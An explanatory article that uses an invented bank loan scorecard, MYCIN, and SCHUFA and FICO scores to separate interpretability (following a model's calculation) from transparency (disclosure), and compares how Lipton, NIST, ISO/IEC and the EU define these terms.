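# Interpretability and transparency in explainable AI: what the terms mean, shown through a bank's loan denial

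## A loan denial and the questions it raises

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods that let people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns models, which are rules, usually learned from past data, that turn facts about a case into a score or a decision. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model's inputs produce its output. Transparency is openness about a model's design, the factors it uses and its limitations. Researchers, standards bodies and courts also use both words in other senses, some of which conflict.

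Lending illustrates the difference well. Banks have used models to decide on loans for decades, and US law requires lenders to explain the principal reasons for a denial specifically and accurately, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026).

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan, the bank's model rejects the application, and a loan officer has to say why. The model is a scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for each feature and compares the total with a cut-off. A feature is one fact the model takes as input, such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments). The scorecard below is invented and small enough to work through by hand. The bank approves applications that score 40 points or more.

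| Rule | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant starts with 50 | | 50 |
| Debt-to-income ratio above 40%: subtract 20 | 46% | −20 |
| Each missed payment in the last 24 months: subtract 12 | one | −12 |
| Card balances above 75% of their limits: subtract 10 | 60% | 0 |
| Oldest account at least five years old: add 10 | seven years | +10 |
| Total | | 28 |

The sum is 50 − 20 − 12 + 10 = 28, which is 12 points short, and the bank refuses the loan.

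Suppose the credit record lists the missed payment by mistake. Without it, the total is 50 − 20 + 10 = 40, just enough for approval. If the record is right but the applicant pays off enough debt to bring the ratio below 40%, the total is 50 − 12 + 10 = 48, and the bank also approves. A letter to the credit bureau might correct the record, but lowering the ratio will take money or time.

Mistakes of this kind are common. A brief from the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2026), cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one. In a Consumer Reports study, about one in ten participants found errors in their financial data, such as payments wrongly reported as late.

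### Where the points come from

Working scorecards have the same form and a few more features, typically eight to fifteen according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). To build one, a lender collects records of past accounts, including, by a traditional rule of thumb, at least 1,500 that ended in default. The developer turns the records into features and divides the continuous ones into ranges, such as "below 50%", "50% to 90%" and "above 90%" for card use. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best fit how the accounts turned out, a step machine-learning researchers call training. The developer then tests the result on accounts held back from the fitting and converts the weights into points.

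The usual procedure is logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum:

log(probability of repayment ÷ probability of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature, often 1 if the applicant falls in a given range and 0 if not, and each b is its weight, learned in training. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of repayment by a fixed factor. If the invented scorecard came from such a regression, a missed payment would cut the odds by the same proportion whether the applicant's ratio was 46% or 20%. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason, as Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a much-cited paper that tries to clarify the field's vocabulary. *Some Critical and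 Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers explained a refused bank loan to members of the public using points from a logistic regression and a threshold.

Anyone can check the sum, but the 12 points are harder to interpret because features overlap. If people with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, the weight on a missed payment reflects only what it adds once the model has counted the debts, and that weight would change if the developer dropped the debt-to-income ratio. Training also does not identify causes. In an example from a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs might label every orange object a basketball. The cut-off of 40 comes from the lender rather than from training. Each lender sets its own according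 to how much risk it wants to carry.

The way a scorecard combines its features also affects what the officer can tell the applicant. On a scorecard, strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another. The Federal Reserve Board observes that loan officers who decide without a scorecard often use hurdles, and may reject an application at the first hurdle it fails. With a 40% ceiling on the debt-to-income ratio, this applicant would be rejected at 46% whatever the payment record showed, and correcting the mistake in that record would not change the decision. However, an officer who reads the whole file might notice that a late payment looks wrong, which a scorecard cannot do.

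### Following the figures and disclosing them

This scorecard is interpretable because the officer can follow how a ratio of 46%, one missed payment, balances at 60% and a seven-year-old account led to a refusal.

Transparency concerns what the bank has disclosed. It may or may not have told applicants which features count, how many points each one carries, what the cut-off is, which past borrowers the weights were based on and how often the score is wrong. The officer could have the whole scorecard on a screen while the applicant has only a letter of refusal. Banks do keep such details private. The Board found little public information about the models that individual lenders develop for their own use.

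Disclosure can also fail to help a refused borrower. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists two obstacles the borrower might face. The bank may deliberately conceal its procedure, or it may disclose the procedure in code that most people cannot read. The book treats both as barriers to transparency, though the bank withholds information only in the first case.

A "black box" is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow, because the model is secret, too complex, or both. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) applies the term to both complex and proprietary lending models, since an applicant cannot see how either kind computes the score. If the bank kept the invented scorecard secret, it would be a black box to the applicant, though the officer could still follow it.

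Both would fail with a large neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of small calculating units. Training sets the strength of every connection between the units. According to FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide for people in financial services, one source of the difficulty is that training can also create intermediate quantities, called latent features, from the facts in the application. If the three most important latent features all depend on the applicant's total debt, number of cards and credit score, it becomes very hard to work out how any one of those facts affected the result.

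A bank that uses a black box can still give reasons by adding a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. One common approach is to run the application through the model many times with small changes, such as a ratio of 39% or no missed payment, and record how far the score moves each time. This doesn't require seeing inside the model. But *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* warns that such reasons can differ from what the model computed. The officer with the scorecard does not face that risk, because the scorecard's reasons are lines of the calculation itself.

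### One decision and the whole model

An applicant who is told that the ratio took off 20 points, that the missed payment took off 12, and that the total was 12 short understands this decision but not the model as a whole. The explanation leaves out card balances, because at 60% of their limits they took off no points. Suppose the applicant has the false missed payment removed, lets the balances climb to 80% in the meantime, and applies again expecting 40 points. The balances now take off 10 points, so the new total is 50 − 20 − 10 + 10 = 30, and the bank refuses again for a reason that the first explanation didn't need to include.

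Someone who knows the whole scorecard can work out the result for any set of figures and can also catch an error. An applicant who has the rules and believes their payment record is clean will expect 40 points and an approval. If the bank refuses the loan, at least one figure in its file must differ from the applicant's. The applicant cannot tell which from the rules alone and needs the bank to show the file.

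With larger models, a person may be able to follow a single decision without being able to understand the whole model. A decision tree is a model that asks a sequence of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision. If every path has ten yes-or-no questions, the tree has 1,024 possible endpoints, far too many to keep in mind, yet any one applicant's path is only ten answers long and easy to read. Lipton points out that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the work of using it to make one decision. Methods for explaining black boxes also differ in whether they address the whole model or a single decision. Data scientists call an explanation "global" if it describes how a model behaves across all cases and "local" if it concerns a particular prediction.

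### From rules a program could cite to models without them

People wanted reasons from computer programs well before machine learning became common. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that gave advice on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning it applied rules its builders had collected from human specialists. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project members' own history, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. A command called RULE displayed the rule the program was using, written in the programming language LISP. The group saw that a physician could use the same display if it were in English, and within a few years it had replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

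*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues first published in 1977, reproduces a session with the program MYCIN. MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays Rule 037. Given three facts already established about the organism, the rule treats an infection from outside the hospital as strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types HOW about one of those facts, the program prints "You said so" if the physician supplied it, or otherwise displays the rule that established it.

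The loan officer's answer also has this form. It cites a rule (a ratio above 40% subtracts 20 points) and a fact (the ratio is 46%), but it doesn't justify the rule. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes running into the same weakness when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but that reason appeared nowhere in the program, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. (Clancey adds that physicians very often could not justify the rules they followed either.) This gap had practical consequences. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, reports that early expert systems failed to win adoption because the specialists meant to use them did not understand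 the reasoning behind the recommendations.

Many learned models have no rule to cite. Learning from data does not by itself cause this problem, because early credit scorecards also came from data, and a loan officer could still read them line by line. Statistical credit scoring appeared in the late 1950s, before MYCIN, and most of the largest US commercial banks used it by the end of the 1970s. The problem arises when the learned parts become so numerous or so entangled that no single one amounts to a reason. FinRegLab notes that some machine-learning models now used for lending are not much more complex than the ones they replaced.

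Lenders have a reason to accept the complexity of machine-learning models. In simulations by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, these models predicted repayment substantially better than older ones and raised approval rates by as much as 4%. At 2023 volumes, that would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. But uncertainty about what regulators expect has held back adoption, particularly at small and mid-sized banks.

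### What the definitions leave in dispute

Lipton concluded in 2016 that interpretability was an ill-defined term covering several distinct ideas. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) still describes the terminology as inconsistent. *Position* (2026), which puts the lack of definitions first among the field's problems, surveyed researchers and practitioners about the explanations they work with. The 34 responses yielded six classes and 40 distinct methods.

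People disagree about whether transparency means openness or understanding. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) follows the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, in tying it to how accessible a system's workings are to the user, whereas *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) records a third use, as an umbrella term for interpretability and explainability. Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* points out that in credit, transparency can mean no more than telling applicants that an algorithm is involved. People also disagree about whether interpretability belongs to the model, as a structure simple enough to inspect or a pathway that someone can draw, or to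 the reader, as an ability to understand the model or predict its output. In ten of the 15 interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), participants tied it to the model's inner workings, while the 2023 paper places it in the end user's understanding. Whether explainability is a separate property is also unsettled, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes it from interpretability before using the two words interchangeably. Some accept post-hoc explanations as a form of interpretability, while others regard them as a poor substitute for a model that people can read directly. A single definition probably couldn't serve everyone interested in the refused loan, since the data scientist who built the model, the examiner who inspects the bank and the applicant with the letter need to know different things about the model.

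## Interpretability and transparency as two separate properties

If a bank published its loan scorecard without changing it, applicants would know far more about how the bank decides, but the model would be exactly as simple as before. The bank could instead replace the scorecard with a large neural network and tell nobody. It would disclose as little as before, but the loan officer could no longer follow the calculation.

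Interpretability is about whether a person can understand how a model works, while transparency is about what an organisation has told people. A loan applicant needs both, because nobody can follow a calculation they have never seen. Developers can improve interpretability by building a simpler model, and managers can improve transparency by deciding to publish. If a regulator demands "transparency" from a bank whose model nobody can understand, the bank may comply by handing over a large number of documents. If the regulator demands "interpretability", the bank may comply by building a simple model and keeping it secret. In both cases, applicants could not work out why they were refused.

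### A real model for each combination

If the properties are independent, a model can have both, either one alone, or neither. Real models exist for all four cases, though some are clearer examples than others.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, publishes a scorecard that is both interpretable and transparent. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations. In March 2026 it introduced a score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). The new score uses twelve criteria, down from about 100 (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). SCHUFA says each criterion carries points, which a person adds up to get a total on a scale from 100 to 999. For example, a person gets no points if their oldest bank contract is under three months old and 69 if it is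 at least 20 years old.

However, this openness covers only the score. Each lender decides what total it will accept and what other information to consider, so a person who can calculate a score of 695 still doesn't know whether it is enough. vzbv lists this among the questions lawmakers have yet to settle.

The FICO score, which comes from a logistic regression, is close to a simple scorecard kept secret. FICO tells consumers the five categories it uses and their approximate weights. A person's payment record counts for 35% and the amount they owe for 30%. The age of their credit history counts for 15%, while new credit and the variety of credit types count for 10% each. FICO does not publish the formula or the points, so the score is partly transparent. An applicant can learn from the percentages that late payments matter more than a new card, but not how many points one late payment takes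 off. The scorecards that banks develop for their own use are more secret, since the Federal Reserve Board found little public information about them.

A secret scorecard may well be interpretable, but only the people who have seen it can confirm that. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, notes that people struggle to tell whether an opaque system has the other qualities they want from it.

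The best examples of networks that are transparent without being interpretable come from outside lending. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released OLMo, a neural network that generates text. The institute published the weights, the training data, and the code for training and testing (Groeneveld et al., 2024). One version has about seven billion weights. Someone who read one per second would need more than 200 years to read them all, and still wouldn't know how the network arrives at a word. Researchers can trace parts of what such networks do, but nobody can follow the whole path from input to output. If a bank used a network like this and published everything about it, the officer still couldn't tell the applicant what the ratio of 46% had contributed to the denial.

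OpenAI took the opposite course with GPT-4, a model of the same general kind. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company gave test results but withheld the model's size, architecture and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety, so GPT-4 is barely transparent as well as barely interpretable.

SCHUFA's other scores may be an example from lending. Journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA still supplies these alongside the published score, including a separate one for mortgages. Hesse reports that some are more complex, and ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls them invisible. SCHUFA denies that it lacks transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). A score more complex than a sum of twelve numbers could still be simple enough for a specialist to follow,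 so there is better evidence that these scores are secret than that they are uninterpretable. They also show that a company can disclose how one model works while keeping others secret.

### What openness about a loan model contains

Publishing the points is only part of transparency. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, catalogues what an organisation might disclose, with separate chapters on a system's context, the system as a whole, the model inside it and the data. Its table of contents also lists functional limitations and recommended and precluded uses.

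The table below applies the main items to the invented scorecard, and its entries are also invented. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Item | What the bank might disclose |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approves or refuses personal loans; unsuitable for mortgages |
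| Data sources | The bank's own loans from 2018 to 2022, and files from one credit bureau |
| Features used | Debt-to-income ratio, missed payments, card balances and age of oldest account, with the points for each |
| Features excluded | Age, sex, name, origin and postcode |
| Accuracy | AUC of 0.74 on accounts held back from training |
| Error rates by group | Among past borrowers who repaid, the cut-off would have refused 18% of those under 30 and 9% of those over 50 |
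| Known limits | Few past borrowers had a credit history shorter than a year |
| Who is responsible | The head of credit risk, with a contact for reviews |

The scorecard shows the features and their points, but almost nothing else in this table. The officer could list the points that add up to 28 without knowing that the model wrongly refuses younger people twice as often.

Each item is also incomplete without the others. According to the consumer guide Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not enter its score. But the full 69 points for the oldest bank contract require having held an overdraft account or a loan for 20 years, which no 22-year-old can have done. A 22-year-old quoted by vzbv complained that the score treats circumstances that come with his age as risks. The list of excluded features is accurate, but only error rates by age group would show whether the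 score misjudges young people. Even those rates would be incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Some of these facts describe the system, and others describe how people built and govern it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* A process-based explanation covers the governance of a system across its design and deployment, and an outcome-based one covers what happened in a particular decision. If the bank reveals that the cut-off is 40, it is open about the system. To be open about the process, it would have to reveal who chose 40, what default rate they were aiming for, and which alternatives they tested and rejected. NIST includes both under transparency, from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when.

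A bank can offer either kind of openness without the other. It could publish an auditor's review of how it built the scorecard and keep the points secret. SCHUFA's tables show the points but not the reasons for choosing the criteria. The new score counts how long a person has lived at their address, and one consumer in vzbv's report asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The answer isn't in the points, just as the justification for MYCIN's rules wasn't in the rules. It would have to come from the people who chose the criterion and the data that persuaded them.

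### How the official definitions compare

The official definitions of transparency differ most in their verbs. NIST defines it as the extent to which information about a system is "available to individuals interacting with such a system", whether or not those people know they are doing so. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is stricter, requiring that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". In ISO/IEC's 2025 taxonomy, stakeholders "receive" the information. A bank that posts its documentation on an obscure web page has made it available, but has arguably not communicated it, and the loan applicant has not received it.

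None of these definitions requires that the recipient understand the information, which supports treating transparency as separate from interpretability. NIST comes closest with "meaningful" transparency, which means suiting the information to the recipient's role and knowledge. Under the ISO/IEC wording, somebody, presumably the bank, has to judge what is "appropriate" and who is "relevant".

The definitions of understanding are harder to reconcile. NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics and assigns them the questions "what happened", "how" and "why", respectively. For the refused loan, "what happened" is that the model gave the application 28 points and the bank turned it down. "How" is the sum 50 − 20 − 12 + 10. "Why" concerns what the result means to its recipient, for instance that a score of 28 marks a borrower as riskier than this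 bank will accept.

Interpretability in the sense used for the loan so far, being able to follow how the inputs lead to the output, therefore falls under NIST's *explainability*. NIST uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose. A bank that follows NIST's vocabulary could improve interpretability by adding a clear sentence to its letter, even if nobody at the bank could follow the model. NIST has also changed how it uses these terms. In a draft, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output was sufficient for judging compliance, and interpretability to whether it helped someone make a meaningful decision.

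In the introduction to their 2025 specification on the subject, ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field uses its terms inconsistently. They choose "explainability" as an umbrella term and define it as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A draft from March of that year, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), also split "black box" into two terms. A "closed box" is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An "opaque box" lacks intrinsic interpretability, which means its structure does not hold its criteria in an intelligible way. According to a note in the draft, access to a system is not enough to make it intrinsically interpretable, and a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. In these terms, OLMo is opaque but not closed,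 while the reverse is true of a secret scorecard.

The European Union does not clearly separate the two properties. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI made transparency a requirement consisting of traceability, explainability and communication. The AI Act of 2024 keeps much of this in its preamble. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where a deployer is an organisation that uses the system, in this case the bank. Under this wording, a model could fail the transparency requirement because the bank's staff couldn't make sense of it, however much its maker had disclosed. ITI, a technology industry group, likewise counts explainability, interpretability and disclosure as forms of transparency. Lipton goes further and calls a model transparent if a person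 can understand how it works, without reference to disclosure.

The broad usage is convenient for lawmakers who want both properties, but a bank told that its model "lacks transparency" can't tell whether to publish information about the model or build a different one.

### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, identifies three sources of opacity. First, companies and governments keep algorithms secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code. Third, learned models operate at a scale, and in a way, that does not match human reasoning, so even a trained reader with full access cannot follow them. Her examples of this last problem include a neural network that recognises handwriting and a spam filter.

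Publishing a model removes secrecy, but it doesn't help an applicant who lacks the skill to read what was published. Suppose the bank had published its scorecard only as program code. The bank could reprint the code as a table of points, or the applicant could learn to read code. Either would make the same model more interpretable to that applicant, but neither would make it more transparent, because the whole scorecard was already public.

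When a model is large, neither publishing its weights nor teaching people to read them is likely to be enough for people to understand it. OLMo's weights are public, but even the most expert readers cannot follow them. Solving this requires greater interpretability, which means either a simpler model or a method that finds a simple and accurate description of the complex one.

A single model can be opaque for more than one reason. SCHUFA's old score had a secret formula and about 100 criteria. Publishing all 100 with their weights would have ended the secrecy but left people with a very long calculation. SCHUFA both reduced the number of criteria and published the points.

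### Is disclosure empty if nobody understands it?

One objection to separating interpretability from transparency is that disclosing information nobody can understand shouldn't count as transparency. Contributors to a proposed set of definitions recorded by the AI Standards Hub raised a version of this objection, noting that disclosure can be so "full" that the information is no longer meaningful or accessible.

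The new SCHUFA score provides some evidence, because people complained about it even though its points were public. vzbv analysed cases that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Some people could not work out why their rating had dropped when their finances had not changed. One asked how SCHUFA had reached the score and received only a general explanation. Another, with no debts and more than €300,000 available, objected to a score of 695.

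These cases are weaker evidence than they look. vzbv chose them because they were striking, and it warns that they do not show how common such problems are. Many also concern a drop from the old score to the new one, which the published points cannot fully explain because the old score's formula was secret. Other people understood the new score well enough but disliked it. One man who regularly compares prices knew that he lost points for switching providers. He objected to the rule itself, so a clearer explanation would not have satisfied him.

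Disclosure can also help people who never read it. ISO/IEC give the example of an auditor who uses it to check whether a system meets its requirements. If a bank published its neural network, a researcher could run thousands of invented applications through it, changing only the applicant's age, and count the refusals. The researcher would not need to follow the calculations, and an applicant could benefit from the result without understanding the model.

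A bank that publishes its model's seven billion weights and sends an uninformative letter has been transparent but has still failed an applicant who wants to understand the refusal. Calling the bank "opaque" would hide the fact that the applicant lacks a model or an explanation they can follow. Some people will not look at either. Fiedler (2026), drawing on data from the comparison site Verivox, reported that consumers rarely request even basic information about their credit standing.

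### Gaming and trade secrets

Other critics accept that disclosure informs people but worry about how they will use the information. SCHUFA's official reason for keeping its formula secret in 2022 was to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking (2022).

How much this matters depends on the feature. Suppose an applicant with card balances at 80% of their limits knows that the invented scorecard subtracts 10 points above 75%. The applicant borrows from a relative, pays the cards down to 70%, applies for the loan, and runs the balances back up a week later to repay the relative. The score rises by 10 points, but the lender's risk doesn't fall. An applicant who permanently pays off debt to get below the 40% ratio also gains points by knowing the rules, but really is safer to lend to. Other features are hard to manipulate. For example, nobody can acquire a 20-year-old bank contract in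 a week. A lender that intends to publish its rules can therefore favour features that are slow or hard to fake, although dropping the others may reduce accuracy.

Published rules can distort behaviour even when nobody cheats. vzbv reports that consumers told advice centres they felt forced to consider their credit score before changing providers. Someone who stays on an expensive electricity contract to protect their score loses money without obviously becoming a better borrower.

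SCHUFA's decision to publish suggests that it now considers the risk of gaming manageable, at least for these twelve criteria. This evidence is weaker because SCHUFA still keeps some scores from consumers.

Trade secrecy justifies less withholding than companies sometimes claim. NIST accepts that organisations need to protect proprietary information, and ISO/IEC note that some disclosures can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. But a competitor could not rebuild the invented scorecard from its purpose, its excluded features, its error rates by group or the name of the person responsible. The points and the cut-off are the valuable part, and the bank could show those to an examiner without publishing them. Under European law, companies cannot invoke trade secrets wholesale, according to vzbv. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that German courts are still deciding how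 much SCHUFA must explain. Since 20 November 2026, however, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026).

A simple model is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a competitor knows which four features the invented scorecard uses, and can submit test applications and see the scores. The first application has no debts, no missed payments, no card balances and a new account, and scores 50. Four more, each changing one feature, reveal how many points each feature carries (20, 12, 10 and 10). The competitor could then find the 40% cutoff for the debt ratio to the nearest percentage point with about seven more applications, halving the range each time. A large neural network would take far more queries to copy, so secrecy gives a lender less protection the more interpretable its model is.

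## Transparency as a mechanism a person can understand

Machine-learning papers usually use "transparency" as Lipton does in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, to mean a kind of interpretability in which a person can understand how the model works. This doesn't require disclosure, so a machine-learning researcher might call a bank's scorecard transparent even if the bank keeps it secret. Later surveys and benchmarks cite Lipton's paper for their definitions.

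### Why Lipton found the term ill-defined

Lipton noticed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He found that they didn't share an unwritten definition either. They wanted interpretability for different reasons and pointed to different properties as evidence of it.

Some researchers wanted trust, while others wanted clues about causes, a check on fairness, or help for a human decision-maker. A model can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. If trust only means confidence that a model predicts well, people can trust an accurate model without understanding how it works.

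According to Lipton, people with any of these goals ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported this because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have given patients with asthma less care. The model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could read the model might have spotted it.

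Lipton sorts the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable into two groups: transparency, which covers the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which covers "what else can the model tell me?" For the refused loan, the sum 50 − 20 − 12 + 10 shows how the model works. The officer could instead give a post-hoc explanation by describing three past borrowers who received similar scores from the model and later defaulted. The applicant might find this informative, but it wouldn't show where the 28 points came from.

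### Three levels, tested on the scorecard

Transparency in Lipton's sense has three levels, which concern the whole model, its parts and the way it learned.

**Simulatability** applies to the whole model. It requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in "reasonable" time. The officer can do this for the scorecard in about a minute. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human ability is so limited that people's estimates could differ by only a few orders of magnitude. People could disagree about whether a scorecard with 100 lines is simulatable, but a network with seven billion weights is far too large under any of those estimates.

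**Decomposability** requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as the rule "each missed payment in the last 24 months: subtract 12" does. But how we interpret a parameter, including those 12 points, depends on the model's other features. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

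**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. Lipton's example is a linear model, for which mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Logistic regression, the usual source of a scorecard's points, has this property under mild conditions. For each past loan, let s be the logarithm of the odds of repayment according to the model, and let y be 1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if they defaulted. Training looks for the weights that minimise this sum over all past loans:

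loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s))

A loan adds little to the sum if the model was confident and right, and a lot if it was confident and wrong. The sum forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights, so any procedure that keeps moving downhill ends up at the same lowest point, as long as no feature duplicates a combination of the others and no set of weights perfectly separates repayers from defaulters. The same plot for a large neural network has many valleys. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training such networks were powerful, but that researchers didn't understand how they worked and couldn't guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

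A model can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two. Suppose the bank expands its scorecard to 4,000 features, all with plain names, and fits it by logistic regression to a very large set of loans. Each line would still make sense, but at ten seconds a line, the officer would need more than 11 hours to work out one score.

Suppose instead that the bank keeps four features but replaces the debt-to-income ratio with total debt multiplied by the number of cards and divided by the square root of the oldest account's age. The officer can work this out on a calculator and subtract the points, but can't tell the applicant what the number means.

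Finally, suppose a committee of managers sets the points by judgement and happens to arrive at the original scorecard. The officer's work doesn't change, but nobody can say what points the committee would choose if it met again with next year's loans.

| Scorecard | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fitted by logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
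| 4,000 plainly named features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four features, one of them an obscure formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original points, set by a committee | Yes | Yes | No |

Some real scores are built by committees like this one. Ustun and Rudin (2016) report in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that developers build many point-based scores ad hoc, combining regression with rules of thumb and expert judgement. For example, a panel of experts chose both the features and the points for CHADS₂, which doctors use to assess stroke risk.

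Even a scorecard that starts from a regression can lose the guarantee when the developer rounds the weights. Suppose the bank wants single-digit points, so it divides everything in the invented scorecard by ten and rounds. Applicants now start with 5, each missed payment subtracts 1 instead of 1.2, and the cut-off is 4. An applicant with two missed payments, an old account and no other problems previously scored 50 − 24 + 10 = 36 and was refused. The same applicant now scores 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and is approved. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents a faster way to build such scores, notes that rounding can produce much worse scorecards than methods that search for whole-number points directly.

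If a rounded scorecard performs badly, the developer can't tell whether the cause is the rounding or overly strict requirements from the bank, such as using only four features. Ustun and Rudin solve this with a method that searches among scorecards with small whole-number points and can certify that it has found the best one that meets the requirements. If that scorecard still performs badly, the requirements are too strict. An officer couldn't tell from the points whether a scorecard had been certified.

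The solution is unique only for a given set of features and measure of fit, so another developer who made different choices might produce an equally accurate scorecard that approves this applicant. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined this problem with interpretable models that predict reoffending. Many models were similarly accurate, but they agreed about individual inmates far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. This is encouraging, but the data came from prisons, so a bank would have to check its own models.

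### From separate levels to a ranking

In 2019 Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used the three levels in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, but nested them. In their taxonomy, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

The levels are nested, so they form a ranking, and a model can move down it as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable. A tree too large for a person to take in is only decomposable, and an even larger one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. The survey treats logistic regression and sets of rules the same way. Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees, and large neural networks don't reach even the lowest level.

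The scorecard with the obscure formula is a problem for this ranking, because the officer can work through it without knowing what one of its parts means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that simulating a model requires a person to reason about it as a whole, as well as do the arithmetic. This test is stricter than Lipton's and makes the ranking more plausible, but it leaves no name for a calculation that people can carry out without understanding it.

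Researchers still use the levels in 2026, though not always as a ranking. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gives each method one main level. It labels decision trees simulatable and logistic regression decomposable. To keep the ordinary trees simulatable, the study limits them to six questions in a row, which allows at most 64 endpoints. Simulatability can require much more training time, as one method that searches for especially small trees took up to 100 times longer to train than the ordinary one.

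But labels for whole families of models can mislead. The four-line scorecard would count as decomposable under this scheme because it comes from a logistic regression, although the officer can also simulate it. Billa and colleagues did not measure how interpretable the models were, saying that no accepted measure exists.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) uses the levels as design requirements instead. A biologist must be able to work through a prediction step by step, and each part must have a clear meaning, so that they can check it against known biology and plan experiments. The paper doesn't require algorithmic transparency, which is useful to a bank that retrains its scorecard every year but of little use to a biologist checking one prediction or to a loan applicant.

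### Disagreement over algorithmic transparency

Researchers broadly agree on what simulatability and decomposability mean, but they use "algorithmic transparency" for different things. Lipton uses it to mean transparency about how training produces the model. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, follows this usage and adds that a person can judge it without knowing anything about the particular model produced.

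Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply the term to the procedure a finished model uses to generate its output. Their example is the nearest-neighbours method. For a loan, it would find the past borrowers most similar to the applicant and predict that the applicant will do as they did. Billa and colleagues also require an open mathematical process from input to output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that the term "can be seen in different ways", and their own definition first covers how a model reaches an output, then how it is trained.

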